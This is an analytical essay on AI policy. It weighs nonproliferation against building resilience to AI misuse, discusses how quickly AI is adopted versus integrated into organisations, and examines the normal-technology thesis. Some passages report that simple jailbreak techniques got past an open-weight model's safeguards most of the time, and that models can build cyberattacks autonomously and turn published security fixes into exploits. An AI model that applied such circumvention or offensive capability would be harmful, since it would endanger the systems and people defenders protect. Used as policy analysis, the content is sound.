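One response to falling costs is to try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for this by analogy with weapons of mass destruction. It warns that terrorists could use capable models to design biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argues that all states, including rivals, share an interest in preventing this. It proposes that governments track advanced chips, much as they track fissile material, and help protect model weights from theft. AI companies would have incentives to build systems that detect and block malicious use, similar to how DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

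Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the reasons for worry. She thinks terrorists will attempt such attacks, society can't yet reliably prevent them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that a lasting nonproliferation regime would be ineffective and damaging to freedom.

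Toner's argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time, which need enormous computing clusters that governments can find and watch. A fixed-capability target covers a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Because of the access effect, that level gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner says what needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

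Preventing terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability target. To explain the difficulty, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could at first concentrate on enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective.

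Toner proposes that governments use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It begins when it is clear that AI will soon have a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. During the buffer, operators of power grids and hospitals could rework their security, software companies could build defensive tools with the best models, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment. She offers these examples as sketches because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

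Better forecasting can lengthen a buffer by starting it earlier, for example when companies test how much their models help people with the steps towards a biological weapon. Delaying open releases also lengthens the buffer, by making it end later, and Toner supports such delays. She also thinks export controls on chips are a realistic way to limit who can build frontier models, but useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement.

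Toner acknowledges that this could fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive together, and she does not "particularly like our chances" then. Critical infrastructure may prove too hard to overhaul in time. New techniques could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, in which case there might be no buffer. She limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society can adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

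The best argument for her opponents is that some capabilities may favour attackers so heavily that no preparation would be enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that is very good at predicting how proteins behave but still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They think governments may have to restrict proliferation itself in such fields. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

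The practical disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start, which she also wants. But open-weight models now trail the leading closed models by only months, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. American restrictions could not produce a delay of a year or two without the cooperation of Chinese companies.

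### What the US diffusion rule tried to control

The US government's most ambitious attempt to control proliferation was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule issued in January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain advanced AI chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, with more generous terms for companies that met security requirements. For countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, officials would normally refuse a licence.

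The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The exemptions were sensible, since there is little use in restricting a capability that anyone can download, but they meant that each strong open release would reduce the number of models the rule covered.

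In Toner's terms, the chip limits suited a frontier target because they made very large clusters harder to build outside a few countries. The threshold for weights was less suited to containing a particular capability. If the computation language models needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, as it did for the image classifiers, then after about two and a half years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a tenth of the computation, and the new model would be just as dangerous but well below the threshold.

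On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so its effect on proliferation was never tested. The department, now under the Trump administration, said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections concern the harm the rule would have done, not whether it would have slowed proliferation.

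### Using the time before a capability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues give a more systematic account of what society can do if it takes proliferation as given. In their account of how harm occurs, someone develops a capability, it becomes available to various users, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. They call the second step "diffusion", by which they mean proliferation.

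Measures that act on the first two steps change which capabilities exist or who can get them. As the number of developers grows, these measures have to reach ever smaller actors and eventually perhaps private citizens, which the paper calls impractical and undesirable. They block good uses along with bad ones; for example, a model without virology knowledge is less useful to both terrorists and medical students.

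Adaptation acts on the later steps. Bernardi and colleagues describe a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving access to secret files. The company could avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training staff to recognise such messages and letting very few people open sensitive files. It could also limit the damage from a theft by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used or where it came from.

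The paper compares adaptation to AI with climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build sea walls. It describes adaptation measures as a complement to controls on capabilities and does not claim that they will be sufficient. The comparison is limited because sea levels rise over decades, while AI capabilities may spread faster.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so it gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme tested how much they could do in a short time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that the defenders found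 more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Anthropic could delay only its own model. In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also a closed model, made a similarly large jump in AISI's tests. By late June, the security writer Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such abilities could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. That was probably a little early. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at the time, significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

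Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete attacks without help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in that comparison, but in September CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

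It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was released in August, and Barry's lag of six to seven months would put it level with the closed frontier of January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By November, an open-weight model had clearly reached that level. AISI found that K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone could download from November 4, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June. The buffer after the announcement of Mythos Preview therefore lasted between four and seven months, and few legislatures could finish a bill in that time.

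The defenders' 10,000 discoveries were a real gain, but each flaw stays open until users install a repair. Until then, publishing the repair can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could cheaply take advantage of this delay in the Firefox browser, using repairs that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users.

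By late October, so many serious flaws had been disclosed that people in the industry called it "Black October". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter about open models, asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise. The Wall Street Journal had reported that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, with more people brought in to repair the internet. A wave of disclosures is ambiguous because defenders may have found each flaw in time, or attackers may already have been using it.

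Access to the best tools was also uneven. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and they single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. A large software company can assign a team to a newly found flaw the same day, while a rural hospital may have only one technician, who also has to maintain the scanners. Open-weight models could help such places, as Moonshot argues in defence of its release, because teams can use them to check old code that rarely gets a security review. But these places would still need staff to do the checking, and attackers can use the same models.

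### One capable actor can be enough

For most uses of AI, the total effect is roughly the sum of many small ones, so it can be estimated from the average user. This doesn't work for a few kinds of misuse, where a single success can be a disaster.

Suppose each actor with a certain capability has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year. If N such actors act independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N. That is about 0.01% with ten actors, nearly 10% with 10,000, and about 63% with 100,000.

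Nobody knows the true chance that a given actor will cause harm, and it must vary enormously between, say, a university laboratory and a criminal gang. Good defences reduce it, and for biological weapons an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill that cannot be downloaded. The calculation also counts everyone with the capability, though most would never consider misusing it. Still, publishing a model's weights can raise N, the number of actors with the capability, from a handful to many thousands in a day, and defences would have to improve very quickly to offset that.

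Being slow to adopt AI does not protect an organisation from attackers who use it. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still lose its patient records to someone who has. The attackers would also barely affect the usual adoption statistics. If 100,000 people, or 0.002% of the world's working-age population, started using AI at once, Microsoft's figure for worldwide use would almost certainly stay the same, because the company reports it to one decimal place.

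## Integration: how institutions rebuild their work around AI

In most of the economy, integration has been much slower than user adoption. By mid-2026 about a fifth of American businesses said they used AI, and the best survey suggests most of them had changed little about how they operate. AI companies are the main exception, and they are the best reason to doubt that integration will stay slow.

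### From buying a tool to depending on it

Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system that can assess claims for damage to homes. The company can sign the contract and hand out accounts in a few days, and surveys would then count it as an adopter.

The system first needs data. Policies, photographs and past payments may sit in separate databases that identify the same customer in different ways, so engineers have to link them. Managers then have to redesign the process, deciding which claims the system can settle alone, which ones go to a person, and what happens when the person disagrees with the system. Claims handlers who used to assess damage now check the system's assessments, a different skill that takes training and practice.

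The company must also settle who is liable when the system wrongly rejects a claim. The supplier will probably try to limit its responsibility in the contract, and an employee who approved the rejection after reading for ten seconds will not want to be held responsible either. Finally, the company has to change its rules. If they require a qualified assessor to sign every rejection, the assessors' reading speed limits how many claims the system can handle.

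A delay in any of these steps tends to delay the others. Managers can't decide which claims to automate until the lawyers are satisfied, and the lawyers want to know the error rate, which nobody can measure properly until the system has worked on real claims.

### Electric motors in old factories

The standard historical example is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David compared the computer to the dynamo in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), when many economists were puzzled that rapid innovation in computing had brought such slow productivity gains.

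*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories were powered before electric motors. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

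Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. For years they replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts. Manufacturers later adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines, and then "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor, which made the shafts unnecessary.

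Most of the gains came from this last step. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that owners could now arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant. They could use lighter, single-storey buildings, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and they could change one department without shutting down the rest.

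Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!. David and Wright put electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to capital and labour, grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades before 1919 and by more than 5% a year over the next ten years. Motors took about 36 years from their first use to supply half of factory power, and productivity rose sharply only after that.

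David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to the cost of scrapping plants that still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced generators in individual factories. David and Wright argue that technology alone does not explain the boom, because the end of mass immigration had pushed up wages and managers were changing how they hired and organised workers.

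Some of these causes have no close counterpart today. An insurer doesn't need a new building to use AI, and the price of a given AI capability has fallen very fast. The example is good evidence that large gains depend on reorganisation, but weak evidence about how long that takes.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers an explanation that applies to any general-purpose technology. Firms must spend heavily on new processes, training and software before the technology pays off, and national accounts mostly don't count the results as investment.

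Take a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the firm's work around a new AI system. In the third year all 100 return to production, and the new process adds 5 units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning the process | Recorded output | Output including the new process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
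| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 105 |

Official figures would show output per worker falling by 10% and then rising by almost 17%, from 0.90 to 1.05. But the firm produced as much as before during the first two years, if we count the new process as output and value it at what it cost to build. The 5 extra units in year 3 are real, but they are a return on 20 units of unrecorded investment, so statisticians would mistake them for a rise in efficiency. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

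Brynjolfsson and colleagues also derive the size of the error in growth rates. Their measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the recorded quantities of labour and capital do not explain. For a single type of capital:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here zI/Y is recorded investment in the technology as a share of output. The ratio λ/z is the full value of a dollar of that investment once the firm has it working, including the unrecorded effort around it. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus that of the capital stock. Suppose recorded AI investment is 1% of output, each dollar comes with two dollars of unrecorded work, and investment grows by 40% a year while the stock grows by 20%. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.4 percentage points a year. When investment grows more slowly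 than the stock, the figures overstate productivity growth.

The accumulated error seems to have been large for computer hardware and software. In the 2021 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures showed. They were more cautious about AI, calculating in 2018 that it could explain the whole slowdown in US growth only if unrecorded investment was 2.7 to 4.1 times the recorded amount. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years.

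The J-curve is not evidence that gains from AI are coming. Years of spending on a useless technology would also bring little visible return, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that disappointed hopes are a rival explanation for slow growth.

### Why countries differ

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies a similar idea to whole countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology across its economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry, which many accounts of industrial competition focus on. He says this spread depends on "skill infrastructure", his term for the schools, universities and professional standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

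In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in much of the new science, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine-based production through more of its industries. Ding expects something similar with AI. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to build the necessary skills, because it can more easily spread computer scientists and AI specialists through the economy.

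Ding's argument rests on a few historical cases that lasted for decades, and AI could weaken it by supplying some of the missing engineering skill itself. But if Ding is right, lawmakers in some countries have more time than in others, and a government can't infer how long it has from a model's release date.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, offers a model that uses a patient's record to warn staff when sepsis seems likely. More than half of American hospitals use it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

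Epic's fact sheet listed a score of 76% to 83% for its sepsis prediction model, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would score 50%. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found a score of 63%.

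Part of the gap arose because the Michigan researchers left out warnings that came after a clinician had already intervened, since these are of little use, and defined sepsis differently from Epic. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

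Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains this version on local data, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays and found much better scores, between 82% and 92%. However, results varied a lot between institutions, and staff still faced many false alarms.

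A model with a good score can still raise many false alarms because most patients do not have sepsis. Suppose 70 in every 1,000 patients develop it, and a model catches 56 of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. About 140 of its 196 alerts will be false. A hospital then has to decide who responds to an alert, how quickly, and when to silence repeated ones. The researchers recommend that each hospital plan for this and test the model on its own patients first, work that Epic can't do entirely for its customers.

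The case supports the view that integration is slow where mistakes are dangerous, but it also shows that a bad tool can put patients at risk long before a hospital has finished integrating it. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the first version before outside researchers showed how poorly it performed, and health systems commonly start using such tools without validating them.

### What firms reported in 2026

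Estimates of how many firms use AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten. At the low end, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share had reached 21.7% by July, according to an analysis of Census data by the office company WeWork, reported by Poets&Quants for Undergrads.

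At the high end, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2025 that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one function. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) criticise this figure in *Firm Data on AI* because it comes from a paid internet survey whose respondents may not be executives. They surveyed almost 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, most of whom their teams had first contacted by telephone or through official business registers. They found that 69% of firms used AI.

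Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the American part of that survey with the Census figures. He thinks the biggest reason for the gap is how each survey treats large firms. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms, but they employ 56% of workers and are the most likely to use AI.

| Source | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
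| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | US firms using AI in a business function | 18% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Firms in four countries, as senior managers report | 69% |
| Allen | Nov 2025 | US firms weighted by employment, as senior managers report | 78% |
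| McKinsey | 2025 | Organisations in a paid internet survey | 88% |

Weighting raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, still far below the 78% that executives reported on the same basis. The rest of the gap must come largely from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that people answering the Census may think only of substantial use, while senior managers may feel pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency. Wording can also matter a great deal. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to any business function, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use more than doubled.

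All the figures in the table measure adoption, but the Census survey also included questions closer to integration, and the answers showed that it was modest. Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that about 10% of AI-using businesses nationally said AI had replaced a task that an employee used to do. It also reports that in North Carolina, which is close to the national average on the survey's main measures, most AI-using businesses had made no operational changes to support it. Those that had made changes mostly developed new workflows or trained their staff.

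Only 2% of AI-using firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. Bonney and colleagues found that these cuts were more common where firms used AI in more functions and had invested in changing their operations. Once they took these factors into account, workers' use of AI in their own tasks was not significantly linked to job cuts. This is consistent with integration changing jobs much more than adoption does, although firms that already planned to shrink might also reorganise more. Only about 10% of the businesses the bureau contacted responded, but it still received some 117,000 answers.

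### Jobs, wages and productivity

Other studies also find small effects overall. More than 90% of the managers surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. Over the next three years, the managers expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

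Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) found no significant effect of AI on the labour market in job-posting data. They caution that firms may have hired less in some occupations and more in others, leaving the total unchanged. Jon Hartley and coauthors likewise found widespread AI use without visible disruption to the overall labour market, as Hartley explains in Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026).

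Some groups have probably done worse than the average. Yotzov and colleagues cite an American payroll study that found significant employment losses among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, but no loss overall. They also cite a study of detailed Danish records that found very limited effects on the labour market, including earnings, in 2024.

Experiments on particular tasks have found much larger productivity gains, often between 15% and 30%. The J-curve might explain why firms don't see such gains yet, but only if they are investing in reorganisation. Most businesses that use AI seem to have made no operational changes, so a simpler explanation is that they haven't started reorganising. In that case, their productivity gains and job cuts would still be to come.

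### Agents that need less reorganisation

The main objection to expecting slow integration is that capable AI agents may require institutions to change much less. An agent can read the insurer's existing files, use the same software as the staff, and write the code that links the old databases. It may come to resemble a new employee more than a new motor, and companies hire new employees all the time without rebuilding their work around them.

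AI developers provide the best evidence for this. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. Factory owners needed decades to make a comparable change in how people worked. The amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, though volume is a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic also estimated, from its own models' ratings, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

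But AI developers are unusually well placed. Their staff know the technology, computers can test most code within minutes, and a company can decide for itself how many mistakes to accept in its internal software. Elsewhere, much of the work waits for people outside the organisation. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to handle a claim, with six spent reading and writing and four spent waiting for a surveyor's visit and the customer's documents. An agent that did the six days' work instantly would make the whole process only two and a half times as fast. Drugs still need trials on patients, courts still have to hear cases, and in some industries regulation also slows the work.

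New firms may avoid some of these bottlenecks. A start-up can design its work around agents from the first day, much as manufacturers in the 1920s got the most from electricity in newly built plants. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms are already more likely to use AI. If such firms take business from older ones, an industry can change quickly even if few of its established companies reorganise.

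The evidence from 2026 suggests that most of the economy is integrating AI slowly, while AI companies are integrating it very quickly into software development. That evidence doesn't justify a confident forecast that the rest of the economy will need decades, because the detailed Census survey ended in February 2026 and agents have improved a great deal since then.

### Entrenchment

Slow integration gives lawmakers time only until it is complete. After that, controlling the technology is expensive, which is one half of Collingridge's dilemma. In the example of the firm with 100 workers, a law banning the AI process before year 1 would have cost the firm almost nothing. From year 3, the same law would reduce output by 5 units a year, and the firm would also have to pay to rebuild its old process, perhaps after losing the people who understood it.

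Withdrawing an AI tool suddenly can also be dangerous. Suppose a hospital comes to trust its AI sepsis alerts and drops some of its nurses' routine checks. If a regulator then ordered the hospital to switch the model off until someone had validated it, patients would have neither the alerts nor the dropped checks. So the regulator would probably allow a long transition, during which the hospital would keep using a tool that might not work.

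Some rules can be introduced later than others. Hundreds of hospitals now use the second version of Epic's model, so replacing a component can be practical even when removing it is not. A late rule that requires better accuracy or a record of errors may be feasible where a late ban would be very hard to carry out.

Lawmakers who wait for clear economic evidence are likely to act late. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that about 13 years passed between Solow's remark and a consensus about information technology. By then, banks, airlines and tax offices could no longer work without computers.

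## Which meaning the normal-technology thesis relies on

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change depends on slow integration. Their policy on misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities will proliferate to many actors within months, so they argue that society has to become more resilient. They do not claim that law has plenty of time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor introduced the normal-technology thesis in an April 2025 essay and clarified it that September in a guide published in *AI as Normal Technology*. In 2026, they defended its policy on misuse in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson.

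### "Diffusion" in the April 2025 essay

In the April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define adoption as a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion as "the broader social process through which the level of adoption increases". Both definitions follow Rogers and concern only how many people or firms use AI. They introduce integration in the next sentence, which adds that a sufficiently disruptive technology might also require changes to firms' structure, social norms and laws.

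Narayanan and Kapoor's "diffusion" therefore covers both adoption and integration, and readers have emphasised different parts of it. The law-firm example in Jotwell treats diffusion as adoption. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, defines it as changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into "early adoption", which surveys can measure, and "adaptation", which shows up in economic indicators. Learning curves and safety concerns slow early adoption, while adaptation cannot happen until organisations, laws and norms change.

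The claim that AI's effects will take decades relies mostly on adaptation, or integration. One piece of evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and make decisions about them based on those predictions. Most of these systems used statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this, because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. One example they give is Epic's sepsis model, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognised the disease.

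They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same cycle of use and improvement wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

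All this evidence concerns institutions that must trust a system before they rely on it, so a rapid rise in the number of chatbot users wouldn't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor also disputed that adoption was rapid, using an estimate of working hours that has since risen, but their forecast of decades doesn't depend on that point.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat proliferation separately. They expect nonproliferation to fail because the technical knowledge is already widespread, a government can easily afford to train a leading model, and the cost keeps falling for everyone else. They list "a sudden proliferation of capabilities" through an open-weight release or the theft of a model among the shocks that society must prepare for. They therefore predict both decades of gradual economic change and sudden jumps in who can obtain a capability.

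### Separate arguments about the economy and safety

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other.

The economic argument is that more capable models will not remove the barriers to diffusion. Some barriers exist because individuals need time to learn to use AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor think people's habits change slowly but fairly predictably. Other barriers are organisational or legal, and removing them often requires many parties to act together, which is much harder to predict. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious.

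The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor favour ordinary engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdowns. This argument does not depend on how quickly firms reorganise.

Both arguments assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, is either incoherent or impossible. If that assumption is false, both could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, since they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

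Narayanan and Kapoor address misuse most clearly in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, because companies must build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, or whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. They note that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They also estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier.

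These positions are consistent because they concern different actors. Suppose a model that finds flaws in software becomes free to download in March. To run it on its own systems, an insurance company may need approval from its security team, staff to check the results, and a procedure for making urgent repairs at night. That could easily take two years. Four criminals can rent computers and try the model on a hundred companies by April. They don't need anyone's approval, and they can tolerate 99 failures if one attempt succeeds. The capability has proliferated quickly even though the insurer has barely begun to integrate it.

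This combination is logically sound but bad for safety, because defenders are often institutions too. A hospital that takes years to change how it treats patients may also take years to change how it installs security updates, which leaves its records exposed even though the same slowness protects its employees from sudden job losses.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce, because malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement and, as Toner also argues, monitoring gets harder as training gets cheaper. In the reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. Even with that physical bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy, and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no such bottleneck,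 so they expect governments serious about containment to go on to restrict open-weight models, paid access to capable models, and eventually research.

They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If only a few companies could offer powerful models, many products would rely on the same one, and a single flaw could affect them all, much as worms spread rapidly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. If the controls failed, through a leak or a cheaper training method, a capability that society had not prepared for would spread at once. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan argues that nonproliferation makes such shocks "much more sudden when they do occur".

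Resilience means placing defences where attacks happen. Narayanan and Kapoor would counter fraudulent emails with measures such as spam filters and browser warnings. They doubt that a model can reliably refuse to help write these emails, since it can't distinguish them from marketing emails. Some resilience measures avoid the problem of slow institutions, because a handful of companies can improve a browser or an email filter for everyone. Others still depend on those institutions, such as replacing an old server at a hospital.

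The historical support comes mainly from computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals. But defenders had better access to their own systems and used fuzzers to find flaws and repair them, so the tools became a standard part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

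Fuzzing is a useful but limited precedent. A fuzzer finds a fault, and a skilled person must then work out how to exploit it. The strongest models of 2026 can also carry out the rest of the attack, which removes the need for a skill that most people lack. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated flaw-finding tended to favour defenders, and that restricting it would be counterproductive unless that changed. In the reply to Thompson, they accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they do not expect a smooth transition.

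They don't reject every delay. In the reply, they say restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time. This is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. They object to relying on delay as the main defence, because if it gains only a few months, the outcome depends on what defenders do in those months.

### The trouble with "deployment"

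Narayanan and Kapoor play down the speed of capability development on the grounds that benefits and risks arise only at deployment. This part of the thesis is harder to defend because they also call the deployment of new capabilities "instantaneous" in their guide in *AI as Normal Technology*. If "deployment" means the same thing in both claims, the argument fails, because deployment would immediately follow development and faster development would bring the risks sooner.

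Narayanan and Kapoor probably use "deployment" in two senses. In their discussion of risk, it seems to mean that people have begun to rely on AI for something that matters. When they call deployment instantaneous, they mean only that a company has made a capability available in a product. The rest of their work supports this reading, since they describe a long chain of causes between a new capability and its effect on society and insist that availability is not the same as use.

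On this reading, the claim about speed is reasonable for the economy but much weaker for misuse. Suppose a capability is three years away. Once it exists, most firms need another 15 years to reorganise around it, while criminals wait six months for an open-weight model that has it. The main economic effects then arrive in 18 years and the first serious misuse in three and a half. If faster research halves the time to the capability, the economic effects arrive in 16.5 years, which is only 8% sooner. The misuse arrives in two years, which is 43% sooner, so defenders lose almost half their time to prepare.

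Few steps also separate capability from harm when the harm needs only a user, as with dependence on a flattering chatbot. And a developer can use a new model internally before the public hears of it. Nobody outside the company has adopted the model at that point, and regulators may not know it exists, but there is already a risk of an accident or a theft of the weights very soon after development.

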